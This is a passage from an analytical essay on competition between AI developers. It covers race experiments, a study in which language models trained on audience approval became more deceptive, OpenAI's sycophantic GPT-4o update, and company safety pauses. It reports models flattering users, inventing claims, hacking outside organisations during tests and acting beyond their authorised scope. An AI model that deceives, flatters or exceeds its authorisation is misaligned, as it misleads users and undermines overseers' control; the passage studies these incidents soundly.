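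The model also omits everyone outside the race. If each setback harmed outsiders by as much as the prize was worth, safe development would still spread only when the risk of a setback was above 0.78, but it would be better for society as a whole whenever the risk was above 0.11. Two-thirds of the innovation zone would then become part of the dilemma zone. The advice to leave companies alone when the risk is low therefore applies only to harm that stays within the companies.

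### Testing the race on people

The Anh Han and Elias Fernández Domingos later tested a version of this race on human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Players saw their own risk and progress, and their opponent's previous move.

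A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the players split the prize if they were level.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player in the 60% group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds therefore had a 30% risk.

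In the two higher-risk groups, players had good reason to want a safe race. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 units each, while two who were always unsafe could expect only 27 each if the maximum risk was 60%, and 7 each if it was 90%. In the 10% group, two players who were always unsafe could expect slightly more than two safe ones, at 61 units each.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected a player's general willingness to take risks to affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs, and after the first round both risk groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. Players' willingness to take risks, measured by which of six gambles they picked, from a sure payment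 to a very uncertain one, did not predict how they raced.

The researchers added the 10% group after players did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose unsafe development 64% of the time, so players did respond somewhat to a large difference in risk.

Imitation models predict a much sharper response to risk than real players show. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for this experiment, in which companies strongly favour whatever earns more. It predicts unsafe development in 98% of choices at a maximum risk of 60%, and in 2% at 90%. Real players were far more careless at high risk than this kind of model implies, and somewhat more careful at low risk. To fit the human choices better, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the link between earnings and imitation very weak.

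### What players seemed to respond to

After finding no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han explored other explanations for the choices with a logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of an unsafe choice. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to be unsafe if their opponent had just been unsafe. Their odds of choosing unsafe development were then about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607), which would raise an even chance to about 65%.

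The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers had also registered a different regression, which allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout the race. It gives a coefficient of 0.282, which is less than half as large and just short of conventional statistical significance. Pham and colleagues refitted the original regression to the public data and obtained almost the same coefficient, 0.606. Their check makes a calculation error unlikely, but it is not a new experiment, and both original researchers took part.

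The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were if anything more likely to be unsafe again.

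Another explanation, simpler than fear of losing, is that a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units per round at no risk, because only winners and tied players faced a setback. A real company that is behind still faces risk, because its system can cause an accident.

### What this can tell us about companies

The experiment supports one part of the argument. People who knew the risk, and could have avoided it, often accepted a high chance of losing everything they had earned in the race, and their choices tracked their opponents'. If an opponent's conduct caused this, seeing an opponent move safely should also encourage a player to do the same. But each player's choices depend on everything earlier in the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the pattern as causal.

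The experiment cannot show how much competition contributed to unsafe development, because every player had a competitor. Measuring this would require a comparison group whose members each played the same game alone. Some players may have chosen unsafe development simply because it paid at least twice as much per round.

It is also hard to know in which direction the results would change for a company. Players risked a few pounds of their own bonus and could not harm anyone outside the game. Some might have been more careful if other people's safety had been at stake, while others might have cared less about a loss they did not bear. A company has far more at stake, takes months to decide, and answers to investors, staff and courts. It can also talk to its rivals, which the players could not.

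### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also tested seven language models in the race. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of unsafe development ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for humans. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano.

Models and people with similar average rates of unsafe behaviour could still make their choices very differently. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people, but its opponent's previous move did little to predict its choices. That move was the best predictor of what people did next, and also of what Claude Sonnet 5 did, although Sonnet was much safer than people overall. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, a far sharper response to risk than people showed.

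These choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Pham and colleagues varied the description of the company's executive for five of their seven models. Describing the executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe development by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference.

A model may also play the game without keeping track of what is happening in it. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but Pham and colleagues do not report the same test for them.

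In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, so adding competitors did not steadily make it less safe. This is only weak evidence against Han and colleagues' prediction that the dilemma zone widens in larger groups, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt. Language models playing this race are also poor substitutes for people, and even worse substitutes for companies.

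### Races in which players can make promises

Role-play exercises are less controlled than experiments, but they let players negotiate and deceive. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams typically represent the United States, China and large technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses its policies and research spending without seeing the other teams' choices, and it can keep its own choices secret.

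The companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Races also tended to divide the teams into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI.

This evidence comes from the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran the sessions and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they do not count how often each pattern occurred. They also decided the outcomes of players' actions, including how safe an advanced system turned out to be. Many players already worked in AI or were training to, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. These players may have raced because they expected a race.

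The sessions are more useful for showing how cooperation can fail than for estimating how often it does. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and companies usually did so only after a government stepped in, for example by nationalising or partnering with them. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common.

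## How competition for users rewards deception and flattery

Some harmful AI behaviour attracts customers. A chatbot that agrees with its users may please them more than a franker one, and a sales assistant that invents a product feature may sell more. A company that removes such behaviour would then lose users, even if the fix is quick and cheap. This incentive differs from the one in race models, where companies skip precautions to save time.

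A company can end up with a more dishonest model without deciding to skimp on anything. If it trains the model on customers' choices, and customers choose slightly dishonest messages slightly more often than honest ones, the training will make the model more dishonest.

### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to appeal to simulated customers, voters and social media users, then measured how often the models misbehaved. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

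For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two pitches. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 customers with different short biographies. Each customer read both pitches, wrote some thoughts and chose one product to buy. In the first method, called rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other pitch. In the second, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' thoughts about both pitches. They did the same for speeches and posts. Neither method rewarded dishonesty directly.

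El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task. To score misbehaviour, they asked GPT-4o a question about each message:

- **Misrepresentation** (sales): does the pitch involve conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive trading?
- **Disinformation** (elections and social media): does the message contain numbers that are not in the source?
- **Populism** (elections): does the speech use charged phrases such as "take back"?
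- **Unsafe encouragement** (social media): does the post encourage or glamorise dangerous or illegal acts?

Human labellers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 messages for each test except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. The disinformation test is crude, because a true figure from the model's training data would also count as disinformation.

### What the headline figures mean

According to El and Zou's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% increase in sales means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time. The increases in misbehaviour are relative, and most start from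 a low base. The table gives the actual rates alongside the gain in popularity from the same training run.

| Behaviour | Model and method | Gain over an even split | Rate before | Rate after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
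| Populism in elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Only the social media headline pairs two results from the same run. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7%; the headline figure of 14.0% came from a different run. The 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama after text feedback, which increased disinformation by 26.2%; the headline figure of 22.3% also came from a different run.

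The sales result is also the weakest. A rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran each test three times, and in two of those runs Llama's rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase came from the remaining run. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much better supported, with about 49 posts containing unsupported numbers instead of 17, and nearly the same rates in all three runs. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

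### Whether dishonesty won the customers

Misbehaviour rose on average in nine of the ten combinations of model and test, but this does not show that audiences preferred the dishonest messages. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, a 57.1% increase, while its sales hardly changed. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. El and Zou report a strong link between popularity and misbehaviour in eight of the ten combinations, but each link is based on at most three data points (the untrained model and its two trained versions).

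The pattern weakened further when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, instead of by biography. Average gains in popularity were about as large or larger, and misrepresentation still rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Models can therefore become more popular without becoming worse in every way. El and Zou also did not train a comparison model on messages picked at random, which would have helped show whether some of the increase might have come from the extra training and not from what the audience liked.

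El and Zou tested one simulated result on 38 people, who compared pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to which descriptions people would like. But the test covered only 49 products, and at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, about one of the trained model's descriptions would have been misleading. Misleading descriptions therefore can't have been the main reason participants preferred the trained model.

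The simulated customers also never received what they bought, so none could return a watch case that the pitch had wrongly described as silicone. Some were fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. They add that simulated customers would be more realistic if people began leaving their shopping to AI assistants.

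The experiment did not include a condition without competition. Both pitches came from the same model, and a monopolist that trained on its customers' choices would go through the same process. The results therefore support the idea that training on approval can encourage dishonesty, but we would need a separate argument to show that competition makes companies train this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

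OpenAI had a similar problem with real users when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a reported case in which a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

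In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the model flattered users because the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. During training, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

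Before launch, automated evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, and OpenAI's published rules for its models forbade flattery, but no test before launch measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to stop a release.

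OpenAI then launched the model because users approved of it, despite its testers' doubts. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On this account, OpenAI only partly tolerated the flattery when it launched the update. It did not know how flattering the model was, but it knew that some of its testers had doubts, and it went ahead when it could have delayed the update to investigate. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

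Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, which the newspaper describes as too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. The company overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back. If this is right, OpenAI was specifically warned about the behaviour and accepted it because it kept people using the product.

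Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier that month. The reported cuts would fit the argument about haste, but they do not explain this failure well, because OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in the first place.

### How much rivals contributed

OpenAI mentions no rival in either of its accounts. In both, it describes a company that listened too closely to its users, which a monopolist might also do. Suppose that a company would lose 12 of every 100 users by making its chatbot franker, with 10 moving to a more flattering rival and 2 giving up chatbots altogether. Without the rival, it would lose only the 2, so competition would account for most of the loss. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real numbers for April 2025, so its decision to launch cannot count as a clear effect of competition.

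There is stronger evidence that rivals affected OpenAI's decisions later that year. The Decoder, a technology news site, drawing partly on the New York Times, reported that OpenAI's product head declared a "Code Orange" in October over "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The company's new model, GPT-5, was not connecting with users emotionally, and OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

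OpenAI had by then taken steps to make ChatGPT safer, after reports of mental health crises among users. Gizmodo reports that these included removing some flattering language that users said had given the chatbot more personality. Together, the two reports suggest that making ChatGPT safer also made it less appealing, which a company is less willing to accept when its users can easily leave. But neither report shows that reducing flattery caused GPT-5's problems.

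On 1 December, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company faced a "code red". According to AP, which cites the Wall Street Journal, he wanted to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and to delay other products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms the memo through its own unnamed sources and cites a report by the Information that the delayed work included advertising and autonomous AI agents. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes an eight-week pause on side projects such as the video generator Sora, and a decision to put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of more ambitious research.

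Competition changed what OpenAI worked on. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, discussed the code red on stage the week after the memo, and said a big part of it was speeding up improvement in certain areas of the models (Fortune, 2025). *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, a later Fortune feature (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025), presents the eight-week code red as an effort to fend off Google.

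It is less clear that competition made ChatGPT behave worse. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports, again from the Wall Street Journal, that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals", and warns that this could make the models more flattering. The warning is Futurism's own inference, but it is reasonable, since OpenAI had blamed a user signal for the April fault. A company can also use such signals well, and after the April update OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. Faster and more reliable answers are also good for users, and delaying autonomous agents may have avoided some harm. In the code red, OpenAI responded to pressure from a rival by returning to the kind of data that had already misled it, but the reporting does not show what effect this had.

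### Why competition can also make products safer

Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain leads to a more hopeful conclusion. In one of its examples, competing travel agencies use a chatbot based on another company's language model. If the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Such accidents therefore raise an agency's costs. Safety training lowers those costs, which lets the agency sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals.

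This last effect is why competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. When a customer switches agencies, the new agency gains but the industry as a whole does not. If the agencies set their safety spending together, they would ignore these gains and spend less.

Suppose the model provider does no safety training of its own. Each firm chooses an amount of training data, *k*, to minimise

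*Ab*/*k*^β + λ*k*.

Here *b* is the accident cost per sale that training can reduce, β measures how quickly accidents fall as data increases, and λ is the price of the data. *A* is the profit a firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. The best choice is

*k* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

The industry as a whole would use the same formula with a smaller *A*, because some of each firm's loss is a rival's gain. With *m* firms whose products have a similarity of γ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the firm's *A* is larger than the industry's by a factor of

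[2 + γ(*m* − 2)] / (2 − γ).

For five firms with γ = 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If β is 1, each firm uses about 1.5 times (the square root of 2.33) as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

Adding rivals does not necessarily make each firm safer, because each firm then has fewer sales and gains less from reducing the accident cost of each sale. With the same figures, going from two firms to five cuts each firm's safety data by about 17%. Tsoy assumes at least two firms, but the same calculation for a single firm gives it about 8% more safety data than each of two rivals. Competition therefore improves safety compared with rivals that set their spending together, but not compared with a company that has no rival. The comparison with a company that has no rival determines whether competition caused firms to tolerate harmful AI behaviour.

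Making products more alike can also either lower or raise safety spending. With five firms, spending falls as product similarity (γ) increases to about 0.82, because competition reduces profits. Above that point, spending rises again because customers switch so readily that small cost advantages matter more.

The company that supplies the language model has a weaker incentive to do safety work, because the access fees it negotiates recover only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a subscription that captures half of each firm's gain, and quadrupling its safety data only doubles the data's value to the firms. It then collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry as a whole. Firms that also do their own safety training make up the shortfall at greater expense, but if they rely entirely on the provider, the final products may be less safe.

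A provider can also limit what its customers do. When El and Zou tried to use OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o-mini to win votes, the system rejected the job because it concerned elections. They met no such barrier for sales or social media.

### Which faults customers punish

Tsoy's result depends on two assumptions that flattery violates: accidents always hurt the firm that sells the product, and extra safety training never makes the product less useful. In El and Zou's experiment, by contrast, no simulated customer found out about a false claim. Tsoy's model also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, and its main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

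Customers are most likely to improve safety when they notice a fault, dislike it and can switch to another product. A programmer whose assistant deletes the wrong files will probably find out within a day and may change assistants. Someone who buys a falsely described watch case will find out when it arrives. The seller may then lose repeat business, which gives it a reason to ask its AI supplier for a more truthful model. A reader is much less likely to notice that a post has exaggerated a death toll, and the people misled when others share it may not be customers. Voters who learn after an election that a campaign speech contained an invented statistic can't take back their votes, and the campaign has already benefited.

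It is less clear whether competition rewards flattery. In April 2025, customers liked a flattering OpenAI update in a trial, then complained when the company released it to everyone. This may be because people like a pleasant reply immediately, but notice the pattern only over many conversations or when they compare experiences. The complaints worked quickly. Fortune reports that by the Tuesday after the release, Altman said OpenAI had removed the update for all free users.

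Milder or better disguised flattery may not provoke the same reaction. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, a month before the faulty update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who were not complaining but describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT and feeling that it understood them. The users whom flattery harms most may be the least likely to leave or press thumbs-down, so their harm barely affects the company's revenue unless it leads to something like a lawsuit. Customers also cannot see whether a company has kept its promises to fix a fault. Three months after the update, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its corrections and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

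## Voluntary restraint, by one company and by agreement

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot but kept testing it instead of releasing it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared a launch would start a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* puts the likely cost to Anthropic at billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected he had made the right choice, but said it was not clear-cut.

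A company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals without changing their incentives. Developers have tried to avoid this problem by making their promises conditional and by looking for ways to slow down together.

### Promises with and without conditions

Since 2023, frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards their models need before further training or release. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. This commitment was nearly unconditional, because it depended on Anthropic's own safeguards and not on what its rivals did.

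Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the appendix. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back that applies only if rivals do the same or only if the promiser is far enough ahead.

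OpenAI had added a different condition in April 2025, when it revised OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Before doing so, it says it would

- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
- admit publicly that it was making an adjustment;
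- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", by which it presumably means more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's condition depends on its position in the race, and OpenAI's on what a rival has released. Anthropic's promise to pause holds only if it has a significant lead so, oddly, it lapses when the race is closest. This matches the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with public capabilities chooses less safety as its lead shrinks. Amodei says that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have to pause unless a few months counts as a significant lead.

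OpenAI's condition limits how far competition can lower its safeguards, but the least careful developer sets that limit. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised framework singled out this clause.

### The case for each kind of promise

Anthropic argues for conditions on a pause because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (announcement quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The careful developer would lose its place at the frontier, and the world might be less safe as a result. A condition can also give a rival a reason to be careful, because the rival can no longer exploit the other company's caution.

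A company may also fail to keep an unconditional promise once it becomes burdensome. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level four of its safety scale before it reached level three. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level-three protections without having defined the detailed warning signs for level four that the original promise required, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did set capability thresholds for level four.

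But a company that makes a conditional promise usually also decides whether the condition is met, and it has a strong interest in the answer. Two companies that each promise to pause if the other pauses may both keep their word and still go on racing, since neither has to move first. If one company's promise is unconditional, its rival at least knows what to expect. In the upper part of the dilemma zone described by Han and colleagues, a company would be careful if it knew that its rival would be, so an unconditional promise could be enough to make the rival careful too.

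OpenAI's test of whether an adjustment raises the overall risk works better for misuse than for harmful behaviour by the system itself. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make weapons, a criminal can use that model instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. But an OpenAI agent that breaks into a company does the same damage whether or not rivals' agents do so too, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason for a company to tolerate such behaviour in its own system.

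Amodei argues for going first on safety because it can lead other companies to follow, which he calls a race to the top. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to use it, which encourages others to race too.

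### Two delays at OpenAI

If premise 4 always held, no developer would weaken its competitive position while unsure what its rivals would do. Three delays in 2026 test this.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. An outsider could not easily have followed the delay. In mid-September, The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* still described the large run as reportedly on hold.

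Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was slowing down at about the same time, after its own models had taken unauthorised actions in tests. It paused some training environments and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Its product teams stopped developing new features. OpenAI therefore probably lost less ground to Anthropic than it would have by pausing alone, even though neither company had made its restraint depend on the other's.

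On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns that its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up a planned October release rather than tolerate a harmful behaviour it knew about.

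Its rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed first place on an independent ranking of coding agents for the last of them. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Withholding a release is easier for outsiders to verify than a pause in training, because they can see whether a product has launched, but they can't see how much the company still uses the model internally.

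Both of OpenAI's delays followed trouble that would have harmed OpenAI itself. After the break-in, another such incident would have driven away customers and drawn the attention of regulators. OpenAI may therefore have delayed because the harm no longer fell mainly on others, which weakened premise 3, and not because it had stopped worrying about its rivals.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. The delay, of at least six weeks, is meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was not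 good enough. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a cleaner test of premise 4 than OpenAI's delays, because nothing had just gone wrong. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial", given that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, six weeks is nearly half the gap. Six weeks also covers more progress than it did a year earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At last year's pace, the same progress would have taken about twelve weeks, with a range of eight to eighteen.

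These figures are the most that Anthropic could have lost, since it kept working with the models it already had. Google's four releases fell partly within the same weeks.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study the model before it speeds up the creation of the next one.

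The loss to researchers looks modest. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If new frontier models arrived at that interval, researchers would be without the latest one for a little under a third of the time, and could use its predecessor in the meantime.

### What critics and defenders make of it

The sharpest criticism comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a daily user of coding agents. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule is no easier to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, and Amodei's essay mentions no monitoring of that distinction and no published log.

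The critic is largely right about verification, though Tech Trenches itself supplies one piece of outside evidence that the delay is real. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A company that lies in a prospectus risks legal trouble, so Anthropic probably did delay something. But this also means that when Anthropic announced the delay as news in November, it had already disclosed it as a business risk.

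The complaint that products kept shipping is weaker, because pretraining produces the next generation of models and postponing it does not affect products that are already finished. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and more models ten days before it listed its shares. Outsiders can check the hold on general releases, which was announced later, by watching what comes out.

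Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. It is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the delay, because a major index was adding the company that day and funds that follow the index had to buy. If investors did reward the delay, that would support the argument that restraint can last, because it would mean that slowing down hurts a company less than premise 1 assumes. But investors can only reward what a company announces, and they cannot see whether it follows through.

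Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. He says that it lost a large part of a lead of several months by withholding its Mythos model from February to June. thezvi says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this goes against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, had called the summer's slowdowns a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

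Adler's distinction seems right. Premise 4 is too strong if it means that no developer will ever slow down without assurances, because these developers did. But each delay lasted weeks, and each company chose the timing and terms of its own delay. No frontier developer has yet held back long enough to lose its competitive position.

### What makes cooperation easier

An agreement has to do better than this by making care pay even when a rival might cheat. Of the five ways to do this that Askell and colleagues identify, one is to raise *p*, a company's confidence that its rival will be careful. The other four change payoffs. In the example of companies A and B, a change to any one payoff has to close the 5-unit gap between shipping and fixing:

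- **Shared Upside** is what a company earns when both are careful (8). It must rise by more than 5/*p*.
- **Low Advantage** concerns what a company earns by shipping while its rival is careful (13). This must fall by more than 5/*p*.
- **Low Exposure** concerns what a company is left with when it alone is careful (0). This must rise by more than 5/(1 − *p*).
- **Shared Downside** concerns what each earns when both are careless (5). This must fall by more than 5/(1 − *p*).

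If A is 90% sure that B will be careful, 5/*p* is 5.6 and 5/(1 − *p*) is 50. A moderate penalty for cheating could then persuade A to be careful too, while protecting A against being cheated would hardly matter. At 50%, each change has to be 10. At 10%, the figures swap, and the most useful step is to limit the losses of a company that holds back alone.

AI developers in late 2026 seem to be nearer the distrustful end. They can't see one another's training runs, and a delay of a few weeks can erase much of a developer's lead. But Shared Downside has probably grown. Between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests, as OpenAI's had, so one company's accident now looks like a fault of the whole industry.

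Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make cooperation more likely. Companies and others could correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, collaborate on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those that keep to ethical and safety standards. Mistaken beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because a company that assumes its rivals care only about profit will expect them to cheat, which gives it more reason to cheat too.

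### Coordinated pausing step by step

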